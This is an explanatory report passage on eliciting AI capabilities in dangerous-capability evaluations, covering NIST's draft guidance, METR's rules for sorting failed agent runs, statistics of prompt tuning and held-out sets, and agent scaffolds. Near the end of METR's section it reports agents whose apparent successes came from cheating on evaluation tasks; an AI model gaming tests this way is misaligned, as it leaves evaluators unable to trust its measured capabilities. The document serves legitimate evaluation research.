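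The January draft is less specific about the assumed attacker, however. In July, NIST recommended that developers assess what someone could achieve with the model's weights and the ability to connect it to other tools. NIST removed this from the capability recommendations in January, although red teams should still consider every level of access up to the weights. The change is reasonable for a model that stays on the developer's servers, but the July version gave clearer instructions for a model whose weights someone might publish or steal.

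Some of the provisions on red teams also became looser. In the first draft, NIST advised developers that wanted to claim attackers were unlikely to misuse their model to verify that an adequately resourced red team had failed to do so. In the second, it advised them to evaluate whether such a team can succeed. NIST had also told developers to rely on independent outside experts, but later made independence one of several factors in choosing the team. It dropped the recommendation to state how long a red team's results should remain valid, but kept the advice to consider what attackers might learn from information that becomes public.

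NIST asked developers to compare a model with an attacker's other resources in the first draft too, but it made marginal risk part of the whole document's scope only in the second. In the second draft, NIST also stopped asking developers to define a risk threshold for each threat profile, and instead asked them to match safeguards to capabilities based on their own risk tolerance. This removed something useful to evaluators, who can use a fixed threshold to decide how precise a measurement has to be. Nearly all of NIST's practical advice on elicitation is in the appendices, which the first draft lacked.

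### The public comments

METR asked NIST to expand its guidance on capability elicitation and robust safeguards, according to Pulse Augur's *METR suggests NIST expand guidance on AI misuse risk for foundation models*. This was probably a response to the first draft. If so, NIST largely met the request on elicitation with the cyber appendix. The appendix's advice on tuning sets and transcripts resembles METR's, but NIST didn't adopt METR's system for deciding which failures to excuse or METR's test for when to stop.

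In its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked NIST to consider a model's "available affordances", roughly the tools, connections and permissions that let it act on the world. The second draft covers much of this under other names, in its advice on tools, scaffolds and levels of access. But it doesn't require developers to list what each planned deployment would let the model do and then test the model under those conditions, which would have met the request more systematically.

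The Software & Information Industry Association objected, and recommended that the US institute give technical guidance where it existed and label practices "aspirational" where it didn't. The instruction to maximise performance is a good candidate for that label, because nobody has a method for confirming that a tester has done it. But a developer in a hurry could treat "aspirational" as permission to skip the work.

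NIST met SIIA's request only in part. It added a general note that some objectives may be hard to achieve fully with current science, and told evaluators to account for some measurement methods being immature, but it didn't label individual practices. NIST had described all its objectives as "aspirational" in July 2024, but changed the word to "target" in January 2025.

The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed several changes that matched the center's earlier suggestions, including more detail on timing across a model's lifecycle. The civil liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology commented on the first draft jointly with Data & Society (2024) and commented again on the second (2025). The Institute for Security and Technology submitted its *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* in March 2025. NIST has not published a third draft, so its response to the comments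 on the second is not yet known.

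## METR's rules for sorting and correcting failed runs

METR specifies which failures should count against the model in the final score. NIST's cyber appendix doesn't, though it advises evaluators to read transcripts and fix the causes of failure they find. Suppose the agent in the example of the crashing program makes one guess, declares the job finished and stops with most of its token budget unused. An evaluator who follows METR's guidelines corrects this failure even if it turns up in the final test. If the agent misunderstands how the program uses memory, the failure normally counts against the model.

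With this correction, the evaluator doesn't have to build an agent that never gives up early. METR hoped a small, experienced team could finish the whole process within a month, but conceded that finding and correcting failures during the final test might take a lot of labour.

### Basic elicitation

METR asks evaluators to prepare the model before sorting any failures. The model should have at least basic fine-tuning in following instructions, using tools and pursuing a goal over many steps, and a scaffold with certain minimum tools.

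An evaluator can tell whether she has done enough elicitation by comparing the new model with older ones. The new model should not be noticeably worse than the previous generation at basics such as following instructions, using tools in the right format and making a reasonable attempt at the goal. If it is, the set-up is probably at fault, since newer models rarely lose these skills.

If a team has several fine-tuned versions of the model or several scaffolds, METR wants the final score to come from the best combination. The team can run every combination and keep the highest result, or run a few and justify the choice, for example with scores on a relevant benchmark. The highest of several noisy results will usually be a little too high, but METR is more worried about scores that are too low.

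### Spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs

The evaluator then reads the transcripts of failed runs and sorts the failures into three types.

A *spurious* failure is unrelated to the model's underlying ability. A small amount of training data, a little work on the scaffold or a bug fix would remove it, and the same fix would work on nearly all other tasks. METR's examples include agent code that accidentally cuts off the task instructions, ethical refusals, and an agent that submits an answer without checking it despite having plenty of tokens left. In the last case, the scaffold could show the agent its remaining budget and remind it to check.

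Other bad habits also count as spurious, such as waiting for a human to approve a plan when no human is there, describing how to do the task instead of doing it, or deciding that a hard task must contain a mistake. Gaps in general knowledge, such as not knowing today's date or how the tools work, are spurious if one paragraph in every prompt would fill them. Bugs are always spurious, whether they are in the agent, the task or the computers that run the test.

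*Real* failures have no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether more elicitation would help. For example, the model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept or fail to use something it read much earlier in the run. METR's quotation marks around "real" are apt, since the cause may also be a scaffold that isn't sophisticated enough, if a better one would take a lot of work to design. A later team might therefore still fix a real failure.

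*Tradeoffs* are failures that are easy to fix on any particular task, but the fix may hurt performance on others. For example, an agent might check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would help on that task but cause careless mistakes on others.

Bugs are usually easy to recognise, but habits are harder to classify, so METR gives three tests for them. A spurious habit should have all of these properties:

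- An attentive person with no expertise in the subject could notice the mistake and correct it.
- GPT-4, the leading model when METR wrote the guidelines, could learn to identify examples with high accuracy.
- The mistake recurs, and mostly in the same direction. The model always assumes that tasks should be easier than they are, for example, and doesn't sometimes assume the opposite.

These tests make sense as evidence that an easy fix exists. If GPT-4 can spot the mistake, a scaffold can include a second model that checks for it. If the mistake always goes in one direction, a single instruction may be enough to correct it.

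### Working on the tuning set

The evaluator runs the agent on the tuning set, addresses the most important causes of failure, then runs it again. She has to fix every spurious failure or *patch* it, which means correcting the individual run by hand. For real failures and tradeoffs, she tries to improve the model or the scaffold without fitting it too closely to the practice tasks. METR suggests keeping a further set of training tasks for these improvements.

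The evaluator can also decide at this stage to patch a particular kind of tradeoff or real failure wherever it appears, including on the held-out set. Patching real failures is more generous to the model than METR's general rule, which leaves them uncorrected in the final test. It is a cautious choice if she mainly worries that the score will be too low.

An evaluator can stop once she has corrected every spurious failure and addressed every major type of failure. If new types keep appearing as she fixes the old ones, METR lets her stop after addressing the top five causes. A real failure counts as addressed after a good-faith attempt to solve it, even if the attempt doesn't succeed.

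It is hard to apply this rule consistently because METR doesn't say how broad a cause should be. In 2024, METR tested GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, and labelled the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs with one of 17 categories. The top five categories made up about 74% of the mistakes:

| Category | Mistakes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bad reasoning | 43 | 28% |
| Bad plan | 25 | 16% |
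| Submitting too early | 18 | 12% |
| Bad code | 15 | 10% |
| Misreading the result of an action | 12 | 8% |

"Bad reasoning" is hardly a single fixable cause. If an evaluator split it into arithmetic errors, logic errors and so on, her top five causes might cover only about half of the failures, and she could stop sooner.

### What may change on the held-out set

The evaluator then runs the agent on the held-out tasks and examines every failed run. She corrects each spurious failure by fixing the cause and rerunning the task, patching the mistake and letting the agent continue from that point, or counting the run as a success. She does the same for any other type of failure she decided in advance to patch, and still counts the rest as failures.

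| Type of failure | On the tuning set | On the held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Fix or patch all of them | Correct all of them |
| Tradeoff | Look for a general fix, or decide to patch this type | Correct only if she decided to patch this type |
| Real | Make a good-faith attempt to fix, or decide to patch this type | Leave, unless she decided to patch this type |

METR's definition of a spurious failure makes it acceptable to correct one on the held-out set, even though the agent isn't supposed to be adjusted to that set. If a fix would work on nearly any task, applying it there gives the evaluator no unfair advantage. This reasoning doesn't cover tradeoffs, so the evaluator has to commit to a choice about them beforehand.

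### Borderline cases

METR says a failed run should count as underperformance by the agent, usually a tradeoff, if the browsing tool didn't display the part of a web page that the agent needed. Its reason is that special code for one page would not help with others. METR does list tools that don't work properly among the bugs, and if the tool failed on most pages, a general repair would help everywhere and the failure would be spurious. The evaluator therefore has to know how the tool performs on pages outside the test.

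Budgeting failures are also hard to classify. A failure is spurious if the agent always underestimates how many tokens a method will use, since a warning could correct that, but real if its estimates are sometimes too low and sometimes too high. Even three transcripts can't show which kind it is, because an agent with no bias will err in the same direction three times in a row about a quarter of the time.

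A hacking exercise in the GPT-4o tests is a more troublesome case. The agent wrote code to decrypt a message, then submitted an invented answer without running the code. Someone who knew nothing about cryptography could see what had gone wrong, so the mistake passes METR's first test. But correcting it only lets the agent continue, and the code might not have worked.

METR tried this kind of correction on ten failed runs from five tasks. In each run, the agent had suddenly jumped to an unsupported conclusion. Staff rewound the run to the mistake, sampled several possible next actions and continued with the first that didn't repeat it, doing this as often as necessary. The mistake was easy to detect, since GPT-4 Turbo, a weaker model, had recognised it in all 20 cases METR showed it. After the corrections, four of the ten runs succeeded. Three of the other six failed because the agent got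 stuck repeating the same action.

METR took this as further evidence that more elicitation would overcome some failures. That seems right, although the sample is tiny (the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 12% to 74%). METR reported no comparison in which it rewound runs and continued them without screening the actions, so some of the four successes may just have been luck. The experiment also gives a reason not to count spurious failures as successes, because six of the ten runs still failed after someone removed the spurious mistake.

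### Judgement and the lack of a test

METR had not tested its three types of failure experimentally when it published the guidelines, but the GPT-4o evaluation gave it some data. Of the 152 failures, METR classified 78 (51%) as spurious, 68 (45%) as real and 6 (4%) as tradeoffs. So people can apply the scheme, but METR didn't report how often two people sorting the same failure agreed, or whether the failures it called real were harder to fix.

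The descriptive labels don't show whether a mistake is real or spurious either. Only 57 of the 152 mistakes fell outside the four categories of bad reasoning, bad plans, bad code and misread results. METR called 78 mistakes spurious, so at least 21 of them came from those four categories. Someone else could easily have classified many of these as real, since they look like mistakes a less capable model would make.

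METR acknowledges that sorting errors can raise or lower the score, but the people sorting the failures may prefer one result. A developer that wants to release a model gains from calling a failure real, while a rival or campaigner might prefer to call it spurious.

Even perfect sorting would miss some capability, because the method relies on failures with a visible cause. METR points out that some improvements wouldn't be obvious from the pattern of failures, such as a technique that makes the model's reasoning better across the board. Before such a technique exists, a sorter would reasonably record the mistakes it would fix as real failures.

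METR's tests are still better than an unstructured decision about which runs to excuse, because reviewers who disagree can argue about specific criteria. A team could also check the tests by taking a hundred failures that others had sorted, spending the same effort on fixing each, and seeing whether the ones labelled spurious were fixed more often.

### How corrections change the score

METR's example protocol sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person. Level *n* covers tasks of 4ⁿ to 4ⁿ⁺¹ minutes, so level 0 covers 1 to 4 minutes and level 6, the highest, covers roughly 64 to 256 hours.

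The evaluator averages the agent's success rate on each task over repeated runs, then averages the tasks in each level. She adds up the averages to get a total, *L*, and converts it into a horizon in hours:

H = 4^L / 60

An agent that completed every task in levels 0 to 2 and none above them would have *L* = 3 and a horizon of 64 minutes, the start of level 3.

METR's first example agent has success rates of 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 on levels 0 to 4, and none above. Its total, *L*, is 3.34, which gives a horizon of 4^3.34 ≈ 102 minutes, or 1.7 hours. Level 3 tasks take a person one to four hours. Suppose the level contains five tasks, with ten runs of each (these numbers are invented). The agent failed 25 of the 50 runs, and the evaluator sorts the failures into 13 real ones, 2 tradeoffs that she already tried to fix and 10 spurious ones. If she counts the 10 spurious failures as successes,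 the success rate at level 3 rises from 0.5 to 0.7, *L* rises to 3.54 and the horizon rises to 2.3 hours.

If she instead fixes the causes and reruns the tasks, her estimates may be lower. If four in ten reruns succeed, as in METR's experiment, the success rate is 0.58 and the time horizon is 1.9 hours.

This difference could change a decision. In the earlier example, a developer had set 8 hours as the limit for publishing a model's weights and expected later elicitation to multiply the horizon by four:

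| Treatment of the ten spurious failures | Success rate at level 3 | Horizon | Horizon × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them as failures | 0.50 | 1.7 hours | 6.8 hours |
| Fix and rerun, four succeed | 0.58 | 1.9 hours | 7.6 hours |
| Count all as successes | 0.70 | 2.3 hours | 9.0 hours |

The developer could publish in the first two cases but not in the last. (It might also argue for a smaller multiplier after the corrections, since they already include some of the later elicitation.)

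The effect is larger if spurious failures occur at every level. If 51% of the agent's failures on levels 1 to 4 were spurious, the same share as in the GPT-4o sample, counting them all as successes would raise the horizon from 1.7 to 5.5 hours. If only 40% of those spurious failures succeeded after correction, the horizon would be 2.7 hours. METR offers evaluators both methods and doesn't say when to prefer one, but the example suggests that they should rerun or continue the task whenever they have the resources.

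Correcting a single run changes the result most at the two highest levels, because all levels have equal weight but METR's suite had only one or two tasks in each of them. If a level has one task and the evaluator runs it four times, changing one failure to a success adds 0.25 to *L* and lengthens the horizon by 41%.

### Review by a third party

METR wants it to be possible for an outsider to check the sorting. The reviewer looks at the transcripts from the held-out set and confirms that every run still counted as a failure has a summary explaining what happened. Each of these failures should be real or a tradeoff, and at least one of the following should hold:

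- It did not appear on the tuning set.
- It is a real failure that the evaluators tried and failed to fix on the tuning set.
- It is a tradeoff that they fixed on the tuning set, but the fix didn't carry over.
- It remained after they had addressed the five biggest causes of failure.

METR's wording lets a failure pass if it is real or a tradeoff, or if it meets something on the list, rather than requiring both. This must be a mistake, because a real failure that nobody had tried to fix would then pass.

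The first item on the list leaves a gap because the fewer and narrower the tasks in the tuning set, the more failures will be new on the held-out set and the less the evaluators will have had to fix. A reviewer should therefore examine the tuning set too. METR's list also covers only runs that remain failures, so reviewers can use it to catch a team that excused too few failures but not one that excused too many.

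### Red flags

METR also lists score patterns that should make an evaluator suspicious. The success rate should be close to 1 on the easiest tasks and fall towards 0 on the hardest. A low rate on easy tasks may mean that the elicitation is poor, and successes on very hard tasks may mean that a lucky guess can earn a high score.

METR gives an example of an agent with both problems. Its success rates on levels 0 to 6 are 1, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 3.7 and give a horizon of 2.8 hours. It scores higher than the agent with a 1.7-hour horizon, even though it fails 30% of tasks that take a person a few minutes. METR says to assume that such a score is misleading.

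Widely varying results on one task are another warning sign. METR's example is an agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 in six runs. The task may be open to more than one interpretation, the agent may sometimes crash, or a guess may be enough to score well. Some variation is normal, though. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Investigating every mixed result would take a lot of time, so it makes more sense to start with the extreme ones.

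A much higher score on the tuning set than on the held-out set suggests that the evaluators have overfitted the agent to the tuning tasks, especially if it also fails in different ways on the two sets. METR recommends testing a less closely fitted version to see whether it does better on the held-out tasks.

The last warning sign is a score that drops significantly after evaluators exclude or repeat runs they judge to be spurious failures. METR regards this as evidence of gaming. The rule is useful against a developer that wants a low score, but it is one-sided. Honest reruns can lower the score by chance, and tasks with faults that help the agent also need correcting. METR allows those corrections under stricter conditions, for example when there is a clear bug.

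### The reference model

METR asks evaluators to try their whole procedure on a model whose abilities they already know, such as GPT-4, and check that the score is roughly what they would expect. This could expose a mistake in the scaffold or the scoring that affects every model. If a team measures a time horizon of two minutes for GPT-4 where others have found five or ten, it shouldn't trust its result for a new model.

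METR planned to do a full trial run and then publish the number that evaluators should expect. The guidelines still don't include that number, so each team has to decide what counts as reasonable. An old model is also a weak check on the newest skills, because a scaffold that works well for GPT-4 can still get too little out of a model that can work for hours.

### METR's own evaluations since 2024

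METR has kept the division between a tuning set and a held-out set, but not the full sorting of failures. Even with GPT-4o, it read only some of the failed transcripts. It used the sorting to estimate how much elicitation might add, and its main score still included the failures it called spurious. It did exclude the fewer than 3% of runs that broke down for reasons unrelated to the agent.

In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), Barnes, the head of METR, described removing all the spurious failures on the tuning set, then running the held-out tasks and looking for warning signs. METR now describes a similar process. Staff choose a scaffold and make small changes to address spurious failures on a small tuning set. They then run the agent six times on each held-out task, about 1,000 runs in total, and restart some because of faulty infrastructure or tasks. They check whether the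 agent had enough tokens, and several people review runs that software or staff have flagged for cheating. This usually takes at least one to two weeks.

This leaves little time to read every failed run, which the 2024 guidelines require. If half of 1,000 runs failed and each transcript took 15 minutes to read, one person would need 125 hours. METR has also replaced the sum over levels with the 50% time horizon, which it finds by fitting a curve to success rates across task lengths.

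METR's elicitation and failure analysis vary from one model report to another. In June 2025, METR evaluated six DeepSeek and Qwen models with about one working day of elicitation for each, less than it had spent on some earlier models. It ran every model eight times on 131 tasks and screened the runs for cheating, but did not report sorting the failures. It said that other scaffolds might elicit much better performance from the models.

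In November 2025, while evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR staff read many of the failed runs of an earlier version of the model. Some failures seemed genuine, but others seemed spurious because the tasks were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent didn't have. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. Under METR's 2024 rules, these were task bugs that the evaluator should have corrected in the main score, but METR kept the lower figure as its main result and reported the higher one as a check.

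METR had looked for faulty tasks only among failed runs, which it called "a highly biased procedure". That kind of search finds faults that hurt the model but not faults that helped it. When METR removed the same tasks from GPT-5's results, GPT-5's time horizon also rose by about 28%. This comparison works like a reference-model check, and it gave METR some assurance that the faulty tasks had not made the new model look worse relative to GPT-5. But it doesn't show whether both scores are too low, which matters more when a safety decision depends on an absolute limit.

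In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, again without sorting the failures. By then, apparent successes were a bigger problem than failures because some came from cheating. The horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it accepted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

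## Elicitation as a controlled experiment

METR's sorting rules help an evaluator decide what to do with a failed run, but she also has to find out whether a new prompt or tool helped. In the crashing-program example, she rewrote the prompt, gave the model a command line and let it try ten times instead of once, all in the same experiment. The program crashed, so the model has the ability, but she can't tell which change brought it out. If ten tries with the original prompt would have been enough, she may waste days polishing prompts for the next program.

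The UK's AI Security Institute spent two months on a protocol for controlled elicitation experiments, intended to let researchers reproduce, compare and analyse one another's results.

### The institute's checklist

Researchers who follow the AI Security Institute's checklist start with an appropriate baseline, which is the result without the technique they want to test. The baseline set-up should differ from the new one only in that technique. If an evaluator gives the new prompt ten tries and the old prompt one, she will mostly measure the effect of the extra tries.

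They also settle on a specific type of analysis. The institute's post doesn't define this, but it presumably means deciding the experiment's purpose, such as comparing two prompts, finding the highest score a model can reach, or seeing how the score grows with the token budget. An evaluator who decides after seeing the results can pick whichever analysis makes her technique look best. The Network goes further and calls *preregistration* best practice in its glossary, meaning that evaluators write, review and approve their experiments, and even draft their reports, before they start work with the model.

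A pilot study is a small trial run before the real one. It can expose a broken scoring script with little effort, and it gives rough success rates that researchers can use to work out how many tasks they need. That number is often discouragingly large. If one prompt succeeds on 40% of tasks and another on 50%, and the results are independent, an evaluator needs about 390 tasks per prompt for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

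The checklist also covers *data leakage*, in which information about the held-out tasks gets into the set-up. In a crude case, an evaluator copies a held-out task and its answer into the prompt as a worked example. Leakage is easier to miss when a held-out task involves the same program as one that isn't held out, because a hint that helps with one will help with the other. A model can also fetch the answers itself. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, NIST's benchmark draft treats internet access as a particularly consequential choice for this reason.

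*Distribution shift* is a difference between the tasks researchers tune on and the tasks they use for the final score. If the tuning programs are 50 lines long and the held-out ones are 5,000, the prompt that works best on the short programs may work poorly on the long ones. The final score could then understate the model's ability even though nothing leaked.

The institute's researchers report their results in shared formats and record both the techniques that worked and those that didn't, mainly to prevent duplicated effort. Recording failures also matters statistically, because a score of 53% from the only prompt a team tried is better evidence than 53% from the best of twenty, and a reader can't tell the two apart unless the team recorded the other nineteen.

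The remaining items cover elicitation technique. Researchers look for "egregious failures" and fix them, make sure the model uses external tools appropriately, and try every prompting technique that might help, including *chain-of-thought*, in which the model reasons step by step before answering. Trying them all makes the statistical problem worse, because each extra prompt is another chance of a lucky score.

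### The best of twenty prompts

Suppose an evaluator writes twenty prompts and tries each of them on the same 50 tasks. She doesn't know it, but the prompts are all equally good, with a true success rate of 40%. The standard error of each score, which measures how far it typically strays by chance, is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 0.069

or about 7 percentage points. The highest of twenty independent scores lies, on average, about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, so the best prompt will look like about

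40% + 1.87 × 6.9 ≈ 53%

There is an 87% chance that at least one prompt will score 50% or more. The evaluator does no harm by picking the highest-scoring prompt, but reporting its 53% would be a mistake, because the same prompt would score about 40% on new tasks.

*Proper evaluation protocols*, a university lecture handout by Fleuret, gives an example of how much a best result can differ from a typical one. Fleuret ran the same experiment on recognising handwritten digits 100 times, with different random starting weights. The median run had an error rate of 1.0% and the best run 0.82%. Reporting only the best run would make the error rate look nearly a fifth lower, even though the method had not changed.

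The 53% figure assumes that the results are independent. In practice they usually aren't, because the model solves some tasks with any prompt and fails others with every prompt. Suppose it always solves 10 of the 50 tasks, never solves 20, and has an even chance on the other 20. The true rate is still 40%, but the prompts' scores now have a standard deviation of only about 4.5 points, and the best of twenty will score about 48%.

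Averaging several answers to each question also helps. According to Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen's *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, the UK institute generates several answers per question, typically five, both while tuning and in the final test. In the example with the easy and hopeless tasks, five answers per question would cut the lucky prompt's advantage from about 8 points to less than 4.

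Collecting more answers to each task doesn't correct for an unrepresentative set of tasks. NIST's *New Report*, which announced a guide to evaluation statistics (AI 800-3) in February 2026, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's success rate on one fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, its success rate on all questions of that kind. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because the benchmark's questions are only a sample. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An evaluator worried about a dangerous ability nearly always wants to know generalized accuracy, since attackers won't limit themselves to the tasks in the benchmark.

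### Three sets of tasks

To avoid reporting a lucky score, an evaluator can choose the prompt on one set of tasks and measure it on another. The Network calls failure to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation. It recommends splitting the tasks into three sets with nothing in common:

| Set | Starting point for its size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory set | A few items, such as 2 to 5 | Trying things by hand and reading the model's answers |
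| Tuning set | 70–80% of the items | Choosing prompts, settings and other elicitation methods |
| Held-out set (the Network's "evaluation set") | 20–30% of the items | The final score only, after tuning is complete |

The Network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set usually matters more. An evaluator with a very large benchmark doesn't need to use 70–80% of it for tuning.

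The twenty-prompt example shows why the absolute size of the tuning set matters. Suppose one prompt has a true success rate of 50% and the others 40%. If the results are independent, the better prompt will score highest only a little more than a third of the time with 50 tuning tasks, and about four times in five with 200. Beyond a few hundred tasks, more tuning data helps little unless the evaluator is looking for smaller differences.

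The absolute number of tasks matters for the held-out set too, although the Network's caveat doesn't mention it. A benchmark of 50 tasks would leave 10 to 15 for the final score, and a score of about 40% would then have a standard error of 13 to 15 points, which is too imprecise for most safety decisions. With 2,000 tasks, an evaluator could tune on 200 and score the model on the other 1,800, with a standard error of just over 1 point.

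Tests of dangerous capabilities often have few tasks, because each one is expensive to build. An evaluator with only one or two tasks of a kind, as METR has at its hardest levels, must tune on different tasks and accept some distribution shift.

The Network says evaluators should also use the exploratory set to check that their early results broadly match published scores, because the company hosting a model may be serving a degraded version, such as one compressed to save money. A handful of items can reveal only a severe fault. If a model with a published score of 80% fails all five questions, something is almost certainly wrong, but an evaluator could conclude very little from three correct answers out of five.

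The Network also recommends that evaluators inspect a benchmark's items by hand, where possible, before choosing it. This could undermine the rule against looking at the held-out set during tuning, since an evaluator who has read the held-out tasks may write prompts with them in mind. She can avoid this by first splitting the items at random, then reading only those in the exploratory and tuning sets.

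Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe a slightly different division, into training, validation and test sets. The institute took worked examples for its prompts from the training set, chose between techniques on the validation set and used the test set for the final score. Worked examples need a separate set because a prompt will seem better than it is on any question whose answer it contains. They point out that, in the extreme case, including all the correct answers would trivially give a score of 100%.

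### Repairs to the held-out runs

METR has evaluators correct spurious failures on the held-out set, since a refusal or formatting habit that first appears in the final run would otherwise look like inability. But the Network tells evaluators not to look at the held-out set during tuning, to avoid overfitting to its tasks.

The rules conflict less than they seem to, since an evaluator following either document can rerun a task because the computer crashed. METR also excludes the held-out tasks from tuning, and the evaluator makes her corrections afterwards. The Network recommends reading transcripts, particularly of failed runs, and considering whether to rerun the parts of the evaluation that a fault affected.

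METR and the Network disagree about how to handle an agent's habits, such as submitting an answer without checking it. METR lets the evaluator correct these habits on the held-out tasks and count the result. The Network recommends addressing recurring types of failure in later versions of the protocol. Because it forbids tuning on the held-out tasks, a clean score for the new version would need tasks that the evaluator hasn't examined.

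METR's method can also inflate a score by chance. Suppose an agent submits without checking in ten runs, and its answer happens to be right in four of them. The evaluator calls the other six runs spurious failures, adds a reminder to check, and reruns only those six. If the reminder does nothing and each new run has the same 40% chance of success, she will get two or three extra successes on average and record a success rate of about 64%. She can avoid this by rerunning all ten. Crashes are less of a problem because a crashed run has no answer to judge, so she would replace it whether or not the agent was about to succeed.

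She can also use the tuning set to test whether a repair is as general as METR's definition requires. If the score falls when she adds the reminder there, perhaps because the agent now uses its token budget for checking, the failure is a tradeoff. METR lets her patch a tradeoff on the held-out set only if she decided to do so beforehand.

*ClawProBench* (2026), a benchmark paper on AI agents, proposes a rule for public leaderboards that helps to reconcile METR's approach with the Network's. Testers should rerun a task only if the model's provider or the testing software failed. A team that changes its set-up in response to low scores should resubmit it, labelled as tuned or exposed to the benchmark. The organisers should also declare in advance whether their main ranking includes reruns.

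An evaluator could adapt this to a safety test by freezing the set-up, running the held-out tasks, replacing only the runs that crashed and recording the score. She would then make METR's corrections and record the corrected score separately. The uncorrected score is better for comparing models, and the corrected one is better for deciding whether a model might be above a danger threshold, where understating an ability is usually worse than overstating it.

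Once the evaluator has read the transcripts from the held-out tasks, she can't use those tasks for a clean test of an improved set-up, even if she publishes both scores. If she has only a few expensive tasks and can't get more, she has to choose between a clean score and a corrected one. For a model that may be dangerous, METR's correction is the more cautious choice, as long as she reruns successful attempts that show the same behavior.

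### NIST's design principles

In its benchmark draft, AI 800-2, NIST uses the term *performance optimization*, which the Network treats as another name for capability elicitation. According to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which researchers at Princeton University sent to NIST, performance optimization is one of four principles in the draft's practice on designing an evaluation protocol, along with comparability, external validity and cost control. The Network adopted the other three as its own design principles and gave elicitation a separate section.

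The Network explains its three principles as follows:

- **Comparability** means that evaluators can meaningfully compare scores across models, versions or dates.
- **External validity** means that the test resembles the conditions in which people will use the model, as far as is practical.
- **Cost control** means weighing thoroughness against computing costs and staff time, for instance when choosing the number of tasks. The Network says it is still an open question whether cheaper versions of an evaluation are good practice.

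Evaluators often have to trade one principle off against another. An elaborate prompt that gets the most out of a model may look nothing like what customers type, and it costs money to find. Evaluators also have to decide whether to use that prompt on every model they test.

### One prompt for all models or the best prompt for each

The Network lets the purpose of the test decide whether all models get the same prompt. This is sensible, because the choice can reverse a ranking. In this invented example, an evaluator tries two prompts on two models:

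| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 50% | 35% |
| Prompt with worked examples | 42% | 55% |
| Average of the two | 46% | 45% |
| Best prompt for each model | 50% | 55% |

A company that already uses the short prompt in its product should choose model A. An evaluator who wants to know which model could do more harm should compare the models using the best prompt for each, and worry more about model B. The average is useful only for predicting how the models will do with users who write both kinds of prompt equally often.

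Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen report that some models responded particularly well to worked examples, while others were sensitive to *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the answers are. The institute therefore found it important to optimise elicitation separately for each model.

The Princeton researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. They found that agents often coped well with real technical faults, such as a service timing out, but could fail when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* recommends rewording prompts systematically and reporting how the scores change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly recommends reporting the spread of scores across prompts instead of a score for one format. Some of that spread will be noise, however. The scores of the twenty equally good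 prompts in the earlier example would range from about 27% to 53% by chance alone, so an evaluator needs enough tasks or repeats to separate the effect of wording from luck.

Comparing models on their best prompts is fair only if the evaluator works equally hard to find a prompt for each one. A developer could spend a month on its own model and an afternoon on a rival's, then truthfully report the best prompt it found for each. One remedy in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* is to report the expected best performance as a function of the tuning budget. A reader could then see whether a model is ahead after five prompts but behind after fifty.

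Equal effort on every model isn't always the best use of a limited budget, though. The UK institute spent more time on optimisation when new techniques became available, when a model came from an unfamiliar family, or when early tests suggested that it could surpass the state of the art. This helps evaluators avoid missing a dangerous ability, but it makes scores less comparable, because models that look strongest early on get more tuning, which raises their scores further.

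Consistent scoring can be difficult too. The Network lets evaluators refine the grading criteria for open-ended questions after seeing early answers. An evaluator who does this while testing one model has to regrade the answers from every model she tested before it, or the scores won't be comparable.

Using the same automated grader for every model doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen warn that a grader that works well on a weaker model's answers may not work well on a newer model's. For each set of questions, the institute typically had human experts grade 50 of the new model's answers and compared their grades with the automated ones. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen also warn about reporting the best of several answers, because the improvement may come from answers that happen to score higher without being more correct.

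## The scaffolding and tools a model must be given

An evaluator who looks for the best prompt for each model also has to choose a scaffold, the program that runs the model. A model only produces text. In the example of the crashing program, the model could suggest an input, but a scaffold had to run the program and report what happened. An agent's score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold.

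### The loop, one step at a time

*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a typical loop. Applied to the crashing program, it works like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model a message about its role and situation, then another with the task.
2. The model replies. Its reply can contain hidden reasoning, visible commentary and a *tool call*, which is a request for the scaffold to do something, such as run a command.
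3. If there is a tool call, the scaffold carries it out and adds the output, perhaps an error message, to the conversation.
4. The scaffold sends the model the whole conversation so far, minus the hidden reasoning, and the model replies again.
5. If a reply contains no tool call, the scaffold tells the model to go on to the next step and use its own judgement.

The loop repeats until the attempt ends, for instance because the model submits an answer or uses up its token budget.

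Small choices in this loop can change the result. If the model concludes in its hidden reasoning that a function is safe but leaves this out of its commentary, it may have to reach the same conclusion again a few turns later. Without the fifth step, an attempt might end as soon as the model described a plan instead of acting on it.

### The parts that affect results

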